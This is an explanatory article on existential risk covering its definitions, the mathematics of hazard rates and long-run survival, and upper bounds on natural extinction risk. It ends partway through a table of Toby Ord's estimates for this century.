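# Can humanity ever be safe from existential catastrophe? Near-term risk and long-run risk compared

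## What do "existential catastrophe" and "safe" mean here?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or the permanent loss of most of its long-term potential. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe over a stated period, such as the next ten years or the next million. Philosophers have studied the subject under that name since the early 2000s, and economists and physicists have since joined them. Much of their work concerns dangers that people have created or may soon create: nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

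Averting one of these dangers would not necessarily make humanity safe. Suppose governments agreed on a treaty that permanently ended all risk from engineered pathogens. Humanity might still be almost certain to meet its end in three hundred or thirty thousand years, from a source nobody has yet imagined. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) is a standard treatment of the subject. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Ord on the precipice that faces us*, he calls for managing today's risks and also for "becoming the kind of society that will never pose such risks to itself again". The second task is much harder, and whether it is possible depends a good deal on what "safe" means.

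### Existential catastrophe

Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) gave the field its central term, defining an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He later reworded the definition to refer to premature extinction and the potential for desirable development. Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, compares these definitions and proposes that Ord's refer to the destruction of the vast majority of that potential, since a reader could take "destruction" to mean that none remains. Ord does include cases in which a little remains, and he deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

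An existential catastrophe can take three forms. The simplest is extinction. Ord described the other two in an interview with Andy Fitch. In an unrecoverable collapse, a disaster damages civilisation and the environment so badly that the survivors and all their descendants live as foragers. In an unrecoverable dystopia, humanity survives, perhaps in great numbers and with advanced technology, but under conditions it can never escape. Ord's example is a totalitarian regime that has taken over the whole world.

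A dystopia need not be cruel, or even unwelcome to the people in it. Ord's examples include a world that adopts a single fundamentalist religion for ever, and a world that keeps committing a serious injustice because it never recognises the wrong. These are cases of lock-in, in which values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. He also includes an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress, provided that humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far. A civilisation could therefore suffer an existential catastrophe through the measures it took to prevent wars and plagues, even if those measures worked.

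Most disasters fall outside the definition, including some of the worst imaginable. Bostrom called a global disaster "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, giving as examples a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade. Writers often use "global catastrophic risk" for the wider class of threats that could do serious harm across the world. Permanence, rather than the number of deaths, separates existential catastrophes from the rest of that class.

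The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives several reasons for not speaking simply of extinction. Humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so extinction can count as a catastrophe only if it comes early. *Homo sapiens* might also evolve into another species, or be replaced by successors with lives as rich as ours, and neither change need be a loss. And a disaster can be existential even if people survive it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that rules the Earth for thousands of years, with no chance of rebellion, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the damage.

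A harder case is a regime that takes over the world but leaves humanity a slight chance of escape. If humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent, yet people would still have had strong reason to prevent the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Under this definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe as soon as it happens, and if the chance of escape later disappears, that is a second one.

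Greaves reaches a similar view by considering the alternative, which is to define an existential catastrophe by the value actually lost in the end. On that definition, people living under a new world dictatorship cannot know for certain whether they have suffered one. More oddly, helping a stranger across the road would count as an existential catastrophe if it led, through an unforeseeable chain of births and meetings, to a dictatorship a century later.

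These refinements matter for calculations of long-run survival, which usually treat an existential catastrophe as a single, irreversible event. That assumption is accurate for extinction and for a dystopia with no way out, but it is an approximation for a regime from which humanity might escape.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, when humanity's potential is lost, which may come long before the visible harm. If this century's emissions made a fatal change in the climate unavoidable, the existential catastrophe would happen this century, even if the change itself came three centuries later.

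Not everyone agrees that early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves notes that the claim is less secure on theories that judge outcomes by their effects on particular people, or that give far more weight to suffering than to happiness. Greaves also notes that some writers think other species would be better off without us. These disagreements affect how much lasting safety is worth, but not whether humanity can reach it.

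### The hazard rate

Safety over long periods depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived until then. A hazard rate of 1% per century means that, of a hundred civilisations alive at the start of a century, on average one would suffer an existential catastrophe by the end of it.

A world with this hazard rate is safe for a while, but not in the long run. Humanity's chance of surviving is about 90% over ten centuries, about 37% over a hundred, and roughly 1 in 23,000 over a thousand. Ord points out that at this rate humanity would last another hundred centuries on average, which is only about 5% of the time it has already existed. Sandberg (2017), in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, gives the general rule that a constant hazard rate produces an exponential survival curve, which falls by the same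 proportion in every equal stretch of time.

The hazard rate today differs from the risk for the century. If a dangerous technology is likely to arrive in 2070, it adds to this century's existential risk now but does not raise the hazard rate until it arrives. Someone can therefore consistently believe that this year is fairly safe and this century is very dangerous.

Nobody can measure these rates by counting past cases, because humanity has never had an existential catastrophe and could not study one afterwards. Ord told Fitch that measuring a probability of about 1% by experiment might take a thousand trials and ten or so failures. With no failures to count, estimates of existential risk rest on indirect evidence and judgement. A civilisation that believed it had become safe would face the same difficulty, because a long record of survival would be some evidence of a low hazard rate but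 could not by itself show that the rate would stay low.

### Four meanings of "safe"

We can use the hazard rate to distinguish four things people might mean when they call humanity safe. The examples all start from 1%, except where the risk is zero.

| Meaning of "safe" | Example | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Zero risk | No existential catastrophe can happen | 100% |
| Low risk this century | 1% this century, with nothing settled about later ones | Unknown |
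| Low risk per century, indefinitely | 1% in every century | About 0.004% |
| Low total risk over all time | 1%, then 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on | About 90% |

Ord rejects zero risk as a goal because he thinks it is impossible and trying to reach it could backfire. He told Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach without anyone noticing, and so diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

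Ord's own goal is existential security, a place "where existential risk is low and stays low". This requires more than a low risk in each century. A steady 1% per century would be an excellent start, he says, but humanity would have to keep reducing it. If the risk started at 1% and fell by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be better than 90%, however many centuries went by. He compares the total risk to a budget that humanity must spread over its entire future and can never top up.

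Michael Aird, who has written on the concept for Convergence Analysis, describes existential security as a condition in which total existential risk across all time is low. He finds two ways to meet this condition. The risk per period can keep falling on average, with occasional rises, or it can stay roughly constant, provided it is extraordinarily small and the future has an end. For example, if the last stars die in a trillion years and humanity holds its risk at 1 in 100 trillion per year until then, the total risk is about 1%.

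Aird's second route is sound, but it requires a very low risk. A risk of 1% per century, or about 1 in 10,000 per year, is ten billion times the rate in his example. The route also fails if the future has no end, because any constant risk above zero, added up over time, grows without limit. Survival for ever is possible only if this sum, called the cumulative risk, is finite.

Other descriptions of existential security are looser. *Existential security*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, defines it as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". This is correct only if "negligible" applies to the whole future, because a risk that is negligible in one century may not be negligible over a million centuries. The entry also refers to making eventual failure impossible, as does one of Ord's slogans. Aird considers the slogan an overstatement because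 Ord accepts that some risk will always remain.

Ord argues that to reach existential security, humanity must preserve its potential by getting through the dangers of the next few decades and protect it by building lasting safeguards. He gives two reasons why steadily lowering the risk may be easier than it sounds. A good institution, or a better understanding of the dangers, can lower the risk in many later centuries as well as this one, so constant effort could keep reducing it. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies to discover. Both reasons are conjectures, and the second is one basis for the time of perils hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is unusually high now and will later fall to a lasting low level.

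### State risk and transition risk

Dangers also differ in how they depend on time. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished "state risks" from "step risks", which many writers now call "transition risks". An earlier version of the EA Forum entry on the subject credits a similar idea to Nick Beckstead in 2013.

A state risk lasts as long as a society stays in a given condition, such as living with large nuclear arsenals. Each year brings some chance of a false alarm or of a crisis that gets out of control, and the chances accumulate until the arsenals are gone. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives an example from nature. Unless people learn to deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could.

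A transition risk comes from making a particular change, and it doesn't depend on how long one waits first. For example, a new kind of machine might have a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe when somebody switches it on, and no chance afterwards. In Sandberg's terms this is an impulse of hazard, because the survival curve drops sharply at one moment and then continues as before.

Every year that a state risk lasts adds to the total risk, which is a reason to end it early. Delaying a transition doesn't add to its risk, and reduces it only if people use the time to make the change safer. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear arsenals carry a risk of 0.1% per year. If the owners of the machine wait fifty years and learn nothing, the machine's risk is still 5%, and the arsenals have added almost another 5% in the meantime.

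The EA Forum entry argues that natural risks tend to be state risks and human-made risks tend to be transition risks, with AI perhaps the clearest case. Since human-made risks are much the larger group, it concludes that most existential risk comes from making changes and comparatively little from staying put. This argument is too simple, because some human-made risks, such as the risk from nuclear arsenals, are state risks. Engineered pathogens are a mixed case, because once the knowledge to make them is widespread, someone could misuse it in any later year. A real version of the machine in the example might also stay dangerous after its first day, or other people might build worse copies. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, he judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to it, but that is a separate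 judgement about size and doesn't follow from the distinction between the two kinds of risk.

Three questions follow. Is it enough for humanity to restrain one dangerous technology, or do the other dangers keep accumulating? How do the threats of the coming decades compare with natural, cosmic and far-future ones? Can humanity ever reduce its total risk over all time to a low level and keep it there?

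## What must happen to the yearly risk for survival to last?

Humanity's chance of surviving to a given date depends on the hazard rate at every moment before then. The same mathematics that actuaries, engineers and medical statisticians use to study lifetimes gives an exact condition for surviving forever.

### From the hazard rate to the chance of survival

Let δ(t) stand for the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) for the probability that humanity survives at least until t. Humanity exists at the start, so S(0) = 1. Over a very short interval dt, a humanity that has survived so far has a probability of about δ(t) dt of suffering an existential catastrophe. The chance of survival shrinks by that fraction:

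S(t + dt) = S(t) × (1 − δ(t) dt)

S therefore falls at the rate δ(t) S(t), which means that its natural logarithm falls at the rate δ(t). Adding up all these falls between the start and time t gives the survival formula:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(u) du)

The machine-learning paper *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the derivation more formally. Cumulative risk is the integral of the hazard rate, or the area under its graph. It can be greater than 1 because it isn't a probability. A cumulative risk of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, 1 leaves 37%, and 10 leaves about 0.005%.

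*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which applies the formula to a period of rapid AI development, notes that a hazard rate nearly equals the probability of catastrophe only over short intervals. A hazard rate of 1% per century gives a 0.995% chance of catastrophe in a century, which is close enough for most purposes, but a rate of 100% per century gives a 63% chance.

Transition risks are part of the same sum. Switching on the machine in the earlier example, with its 5% risk, would immediately add about 0.05 to the cumulative risk.

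If the cumulative risk over an infinite future levels off at a finite number X, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe is exp(−X), which is above zero. If the cumulative risk grows without limit, that chance is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from this condition in their economic model of human-made risk.

Statisticians less often see a cumulative hazard that stays finite, because most of the things they study are certain to end. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of research on human lifespans, explains that cumulative hazard should normally tend to infinity. If it doesn't, some share of the population, called the "cure fraction", never experiences the event. Humanity would belong to a cure fraction if it became lastingly safe.

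### Why a constant rate always ends in catastrophe

If the hazard rate never changes, the cumulative risk is the rate multiplied by the time, so it keeps growing. At a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century, a tenth of the 1% discussed earlier, the cumulative risk reaches about 10 after a million years (10,000 centuries), and the chance of survival is about 0.005%. After two million years, the chance of survival is roughly 1 in 500 million.

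Lowering a constant yearly risk postpones the catastrophe but doesn't prevent it. The Stern Review, a well-known report on the economics of climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that this would leave less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The odds are the same for the million years above, because the yearly risk there is a hundred times lower and the period is a hundred times longer.

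Under a constant yearly risk, surviving for a long time would also bring a society no closer to safety. A society that had already lasted a million years would have the same prospects as one just starting out.

Even if the yearly risk falls, catastrophe is eventually certain if the risk never drops below some fixed level above zero. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), a mathematical paper on what it takes for anything to last for ever, shows this with a simple bound. If some event, such as the paper's example of a giant comet, has a constant probability ε of destroying everything in any year, the chance of lasting n years is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, whatever else people do to protect themselves. That limit approaches zero as n grows. Humanity could therefore eliminate every danger of its own making and still have no chance of surviving for ever, if a constant natural risk remained.

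A floor under the yearly risk can be easy to overlook in a model of a safe future. The EA Forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* examines a model in which risk drops sharply after a time of perils, but only to 1 in 10,000 per period. If a period is a year, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³.

### How fast the risk must fall

Suppose the risk is 1 in 6 in the first century. The table compares a constant risk with three ways the risk might fall.

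| Risk in century n | Risk in the 10th century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries | Survive 10,000 centuries | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1/6 | 1 in 6 | 16% | About 1 in 80 million | Practically zero | 0% |
| Starts at 1/6 and halves each century | 1 in 3,072 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1/(6n²) | 1 in 600 | 76% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 1/(6n) | 1 in 60 | 60% | 41% | 19% | 0% |

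These are probabilities per century, so the chance of surviving several centuries is the product of the chances of surviving each one. The condition for lasting survival stays almost the same. A risk of 1 in 6 or less adds between 1 and 1.1 times its own size to the cumulative risk, so the cumulative risk is finite exactly when the risks for each century add up to a finite total.

If the risk starts at 1 in 6 and halves each century, the sum is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 and so on, which never exceeds 1/3. Eubanks points out that an endless future in which the risk keeps shrinking by a fixed proportion is about as dangerous as a fixed number of centuries at the starting level. For a risk that halves each century, that number is two, so humanity's whole future would be about as dangerous as two centuries at 1 in 6. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, so the number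 is ten. Ten centuries at 1% leave a survival chance of about 90%.

Population growth might make the risk fall this fast. In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg considers a population that grows exponentially and dies out only if a disaster is large enough to kill everyone. Some of these populations die out early, but for the rest the risk declines exponentially and they can last indefinitely. This result doesn't hold if disasters grow along with the population.

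When the risk is 1/(6n²), the sum is π²/36, or about 0.27. This is less than 1/3, so more civilisations survive than when the risk halves each century, even though halving eventually brings the risk down much faster. The two paths are equally dangerous in the first century, but 1/(6n²) is lower from the second century to the sixth, when most of the remaining danger occurs, and halving's faster fall comes too late to make up the difference.

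A risk of 1/(6n) also falls every century and also approaches zero, but its sum is infinite. Without the factor of 1/6, the terms can be split into groups that each add up to more than 1/2, starting with 1/3 + 1/4, then the next four terms, then the next eight. There is always another group, so the total passes any limit.

The chance of survival then declines very slowly. It halves only when the number of centuries increases 64-fold, so 19% of civilisations would still exist after a million years. Their risk would have fallen every century and would by then be only 1 in 60,000 per century, but they would still be certain to suffer an existential catastrophe eventually.

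For lasting survival to be possible, the hazard rate must fall at least slightly faster than 1/n. Eubanks shows that a rate proportional to 1/n raised to any power greater than 1 gives some chance of surviving for ever. But that chance can be tiny if the power is close to 1. With a first-century risk of 1 in 6, the chance is about 17% if the risk falls in proportion to 1/n¹·¹, and roughly 1 in 20 million if it falls in proportion to 1/n¹·⁰¹. Lasting survival is likely only if the cumulative risk is small as well as finite.

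A downward trend can also be the net result of two opposing forces. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety policies and tools reduce the hazard rate in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², while advancing technology multiplies it by (1 + t)ᵏ. If k is 0.5, the cumulative risk is finite. If k is 1.5, it is infinite, although the hazard rate is falling at every moment in both cases. People living through the two histories would both see safety measures winning, but in one history they would not be winning fast enough. (Whether faster technological progress would help is a separate question, taken up under halting technology.)

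For survival to last, dangerous periods would also have to become less dangerous as well as rarer, or eventually stop. A civilisation might face a 1 in 6 risk in its 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th centuries, and so on, and no risk in between. The gap between crises grows tenfold each time, so the average risk per century tends to zero. But the crises never stop, so the sum of the risks is infinite. About 40% of such civilisations would survive the first 10,000 centuries, and none would survive for ever.

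### If the future has an end

A constant risk is compatible with safety if it has to last only for a limited time. To keep the total risk over T years at about 1%, the yearly risk must be about 1 in 100 × T:

- For a million years, it must be 1 in 100 million.
- For a billion years, it must be 1 in 100 billion.
- For a trillion years, it must be 1 in 100 trillion, as in the earlier example of a humanity that lasts until the stars die.

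Even a less ambitious target, a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, would require an average risk of about 1 in 14 million per century.

These figures show that a claim about total risk can easily sound modest while implying an extraordinary claim about the risk in each century. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often overlook this. If the risk per century starts at 1%, cutting humanity's total risk over a billion years from near certainty to 50% means reducing the risk per century more than a hundred-thousandfold and keeping it that low.

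### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far take the risk as known. Suppose instead that we think there is a 90% chance that the risk is 1% in every century forever, and a 10% chance that it is zero. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 0.9 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.1. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the chance of survival tends to 10%.

It is tempting to average the two rates first and use the result, 0.9% per century. The table shows what goes wrong.

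| Centuries survived | Chance of surviving this long | Same chance at a constant 0.9% | Credence that the risk is zero, given survival | Expected risk in the next century, given survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 100 | 43% | 40% | 23% | 0.77% |
| 500 | 11% | 1.1% | 94% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.01% | 99.96% | 0.0004% |

The average risk gives the right chance of survival for the first century, but then becomes steadily more misleading. After a thousand centuries, it understates that chance by a factor of more than 800, because using the average assumes that humanity certainly faces a moderate risk, when the real possibilities are a larger risk or none.

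Averaging the possible yearly risks gives the wrong chance of survival even for estimates that economists use. *Extinction risk and longtermism* notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the Stern Review's extinction risk of 0.1% per year was too high by at least a factor of ten. Someone who found 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, but using the average of the two rates would give 0.4%.

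Averaging is especially misleading when a danger may not exist. The essay's example is superintelligent AI, which might be impossible. It quotes Talbot Page's remark that in such cases "there is only one 'trial'", because the hypothesis is either true or false and humanity doesn't face a new chance of its being true each year. A 1 in 10 chance that a danger exists and carries a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 is therefore very different from a yearly risk that is certainly 1 in 10,000. The first leaves at least a 90% chance of never succumbing to that danger, while the second leaves no chance of escaping it forever.

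Averaging a hazard rate over time, by contrast, doesn't change the chance of survival. If the rate is known to alternate between 0.5% and 1.5% per century, the chance of surviving any long period is the same as at a steady 1%, because it depends only on the sum of the rates over that period. *the discount rate is not zero*, an EA Forum essay, relies on this when it treats the long-run risk as the constant average of unknowable fluctuations and estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years. But one commenter objected that the risk depends on technology, population and values, which follow trends. Others added that the essay should run the calculation separately for each possible rate and then average the results.

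The order of averaging makes a large difference. If the safer case in the example above has a risk of one in a million per century instead of zero, averaging the rates first gives an expected future of about 111 centuries. Calculating the expected future under each rate and then averaging gives about 100,000 centuries. Almost all of the larger figure comes from the 10% credence in the safer case.

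Economists know a version of this result from work on discounting, the practice of giving less weight to later benefits. In the comments on the same essay, Carl Shulman cites a paper by Martin Weitzman, who showed that if the right discount rate is uncertain, the average over long periods approaches the lowest plausible rate. Economists have long disputed whether Weitzman averaged the right quantity, since averaging future values instead of present ones gives the opposite result. The dispute doesn't arise for survival, because probability theory requires averaging the chances of survival.

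However, a wide spread of possible rates doesn't guarantee a chance of lasting for ever. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, considers a constant rate that is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum K. The chance of surviving to time t then approaches 1/(Kt), so it falls much more slowly than at any known rate. With a maximum of 2% per century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries is 5%, compared with 0.004% at a known rate of 1%. But the chance still tends to zero, because the expected hazard rate, given survival, falls roughly as 1/t, which is too slow, as explained above. Lasting survival requires a nonzero credence in a future whose cumulative risk is finite, such as the 10% in the example.

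### What survivors could conclude

In that example, people alive after about 219 centuries, or 22,000 years, should give even odds that they live in the safe case. People alive after 500 centuries should be 94% confident that they do. Long survival is much more likely if the risk is zero, so by ordinary Bayesian reasoning, observing it should raise people's confidence that the risk is zero.

The average risk among surviving civilisations can fall without any of them becoming safer. Suppose there are a thousand civilisations, of which 900 have a risk of 1% per century and 100 have none. After a thousand centuries about 100 remain, almost all from the safe group. The average risk among the survivors has fallen to almost zero, yet no civilisation has reduced its own. Ord calls this kind of change evidential rather than causal, and compares it to watching a radioactive atom of unknown type. The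 longer the atom lasts, the longer one should expect it to last, although it hasn't changed. Expected survival time can grow in this way even for something that is becoming more fragile, provided its hazard rate rises no faster than a power of time. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used the same reasoning to explain why people in experiments discount short delays more steeply than long ones.

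Humanity can't apply this inference directly to its own past, because the example assumes that each civilisation's risk is constant, whereas humanity's risks have changed. Some two thousand centuries of survival are evidence about dangers that were present throughout, but not much evidence about a technology invented last year.

The mathematics also can't show that the safe case is real. The calculation gives a 10% chance of lasting survival because it starts with a 10% credence in the safe case, and people disagree widely about the right number. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5% or 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%, its author replied that it was a subjective judgement. Shulman thinks a surviving civilisation would have a more than 50% chance of reaching a robustly safe state.

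Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is more sceptical of one influential version of the time of perils, in which well-designed AI lowers existential risk and keeps it low. It lists 18 premises that the case for this version may require, and suggests that the probability of all of them being true could be below 1%. Some of these premises concern morality and the value of the future, so the probability of lasting low risk alone could be considerably higher. If the probability of lasting low risk were 1%, the chance of long-run survival in the example would also approach 1%, and humanity would have to survive about 46,000 years before it could consider the safe case as likely as not.

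## How do natural dangers compare with those humanity makes?

Natural risk is existential risk from causes that humans do not create, such as asteroids, volcanoes and exploding stars. Humanity has survived these dangers for so long that researchers can use its record of survival to put an upper limit on the chance of natural extinction. Most human-made dangers are too recent for this method, so researchers have to rely on judgement. Their estimates of human-made risk this century range from about 1% to almost 20%, and even the low ones are probably well above the natural risk.

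### An upper limit from the survival record

One way to estimate natural risk is to list every hazard, work out how often each occurs and how likely it is to kill everyone, and add up the results, but the list may be incomplete. Ord points out in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020) that scientists confirmed only in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and that the theory that an asteroid killed off the dinosaurs dates from 1980. A list drawn up in 1950 would probably have left asteroids out.

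*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) avoids this problem by starting from how long humanity has lasted. *Homo sapiens* has survived every natural hazard, known or unknown, for about 200,000 years. If the yearly extinction rate is a constant μ, the survival formula from the previous section gives the chance of lasting t years as exp(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year, a species would have about one chance in 500 million of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower.

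The paper calculates the extinction rates at which humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance and a one-in-a-million chance of surviving this long. It repeats the calculation for several possible starting dates, since a longer record of survival gives a stricter limit on the rate.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in 10 chance of lasting this long | Yearly risk that gives a 1 in a million chance |
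|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* fossils from Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Older fossils from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude from the shortest record that the yearly chance of natural extinction is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. They conclude from the longest that it is probably below 1 in 870,000. If the chance varied over time, these limits apply to its average over the period each record covers.

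If the true rate were at the limit, humanity would have had a one-in-ten chance of lasting this long. The chance that the true rate is higher than the limit also depends on which rates seemed plausible beforehand. It is one in ten for someone who began by considering every rate equally likely, and lower for someone who already thought low rates more plausible.

The figure of 1 in 870,000 is the least secure of the main results. It relies on the weaker, one-in-ten standard and on the survival of the whole genus as evidence about a single species. *Homo* has lasted two million years, but *Homo habilis*, *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals all died out during that time. A genus survives as long as any of its species does, so its survival is weaker evidence about the risk to each one.

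### Could the survivors be misled?

Humanity's long survival may not show that natural dangers are small, because only survivors can examine the record, and they would find a long one even if they had been extremely lucky. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) is an early statement of this worry.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* models the probability that a catastrophe occurs and the probability that humans still appear afterwards. Suppose half of all Earth-like planets suffer a certain catastrophe, and observers later evolve on one in ten of those planets and on all of the others. Only about 9% of the planets with observers would then have had the catastrophe, so the observers would greatly underestimate the 50% risk.

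Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how much this could distort their limits by assuming that early humans had to pass a further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own record. They recalculate the limits given that this step came before extinction. The size of the distortion depends on how they model the step's timing.

If the step is a chance event that could happen in any year, the distortion is small. With an average wait of 20,000 years, the strictest test gives a limit of about 1 in 13,700 per year instead of 1 in 14,000. Even if the average wait is billions of years, that limit rises only to about 1 in 12,000, and the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises to roughly 1 in 50,000.

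The effect is limited because a high extinction rate leaves little time for the step to happen. Suppose humans typically die out after 1,000 years but need a million years to develop science. The few populations that develop science before dying out will usually do so within the first thousand years or so, so their record of survival would be much shorter than ours.

This reasoning fails if science can't arrive early. If it always took exactly 195,000 years, every scientific species would have survived at least that long, so only the last 5,000 years of our record would be evidence of a low risk. Models in which the chance of developing science rises very steeply with time, or in which many steps must happen in sequence, have nearly the same effect.

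The paper rejects these models because they require too much confidence that science could not have developed sooner. A high extinction rate is consistent with our record only if an early start was even less likely than a run of luck with odds of hundreds of millions to one. The archaeological record also suggests that the timing was flexible, although the evidence concerns art and tools rather than science. Some communities in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

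The extinction rates of other species provide a separate check, because most of those species could have died out without preventing humans from evolving. The paper's highest cited estimate for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. The median human-like species lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record. Both figures imply annual risks far below 1 in 87,000. But the highest mammal estimate is slightly above 1 in 870,000, which is another reason to treat 1 in 870,000 as a plausible level of risk rather than a firm ceiling.

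A catastrophe that destroyed the whole planet, such as vacuum decay, would leave no other species for comparison. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) instead use the ages of planets and the Earth's relatively late formation to put the rate of such catastrophes below one per billion years, with 99.9% confidence.

### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Ord thinks most natural risks have fallen. Humans spent about 130,000 of the last 200,000 years only in Africa, where a change in one continent's climate might have driven them extinct. They now live on several continents, grow many crops and have technologies their ancestors lacked.

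*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an objection by the risk researcher Seth Baum, who argues that the limit doesn't account for how natural hazards could interact with the fragile systems people now depend on. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate, or air travel might spread a disease that would once have stayed in one region.

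Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but show how large the effect would have to be. For natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction per year now, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the danger by at least 14 under their most cautious limit, and by at least 870 under their most optimistic one. Most of the danger would then come from modern conditions, so it would make more sense to count it as human-made.

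The survival record is also evidence only about extinction, while existential catastrophes include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. For most of the last 200,000 years everyone was a forager, so there was no civilisation to lose. An eruption that killed 99% of people 100,000 years ago would still count as survival in that record, but a similar eruption today might end civilisation for good.

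### The main natural hazards

Asteroids are the natural danger astronomers know most about. An asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, has roughly a 1 in 1.5 million chance of hitting the Earth in an average century. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers believe they have found all four asteroids of this size in orbits near the Earth, and none will hit in the next hundred years. The risk for this century is therefore at most a hundredth of the average. Astronomers have also found about 95% of the estimated 920 asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres across.

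Comets are harder to deal with than asteroids. The largest of each are about equally likely to hit the Earth, but comets often travel faster and arrive from the distant solar system with little warning. Current technology cannot deflect either at this size. An asteroid 10 kilometres across has about a thousand times the mass of one 1 kilometre across, and Ord found that none of the proposed deflection methods would work on objects large enough to threaten extinction.

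Supervolcanoes, which throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, erupt much more often than large asteroids strike. A recent estimate is once every 17,000 years, although an older one is once every 1.1 million. If the recent estimate is right, most of these eruptions can't be deadly enough to end the species, because humanity has survived too many of them. The largest of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers once thought it had nearly wiped out humanity, but later evidence makes this unlikely. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most species of great ape show no sign of a population crash at the time.

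Flood basalts, enormous outpourings of lava that last hundreds of thousands of years, may be more dangerous. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that these eruptions probably played a significant role in three of the five largest mass extinctions, but they occur only once every 20 to 30 million years.

Asteroids and supervolcanoes would do most of their damage by filling the upper atmosphere with particles that block sunlight and shorten the growing season. Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could have a similar effect. Food stocks, or ways of producing food without much sunlight, would therefore help against all three dangers.

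Radiation from a nearby exploding star, or supernova, would threaten the Earth mainly by damaging the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light from the Sun. The star would have to be within about 30 light years, and none that close appears to be near the end of its life. Gamma-ray bursts release a comparable amount of energy in two narrow beams, so they can do damage from much farther away, but the beams would usually miss the Earth. Estimates of how often such events seriously affect the Earth range from once every 100 million years to once every 500 million.

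### Ord's estimates for this century

In *The Precipice*, Ord gives his best estimates of existential risk over the next hundred years. The table shows these estimates as his interviewers read them out, plus his total for natural risk.

| Source of risk | Chance of existential catastrophe in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts | 1 in 1 billion |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1 million |
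| Supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
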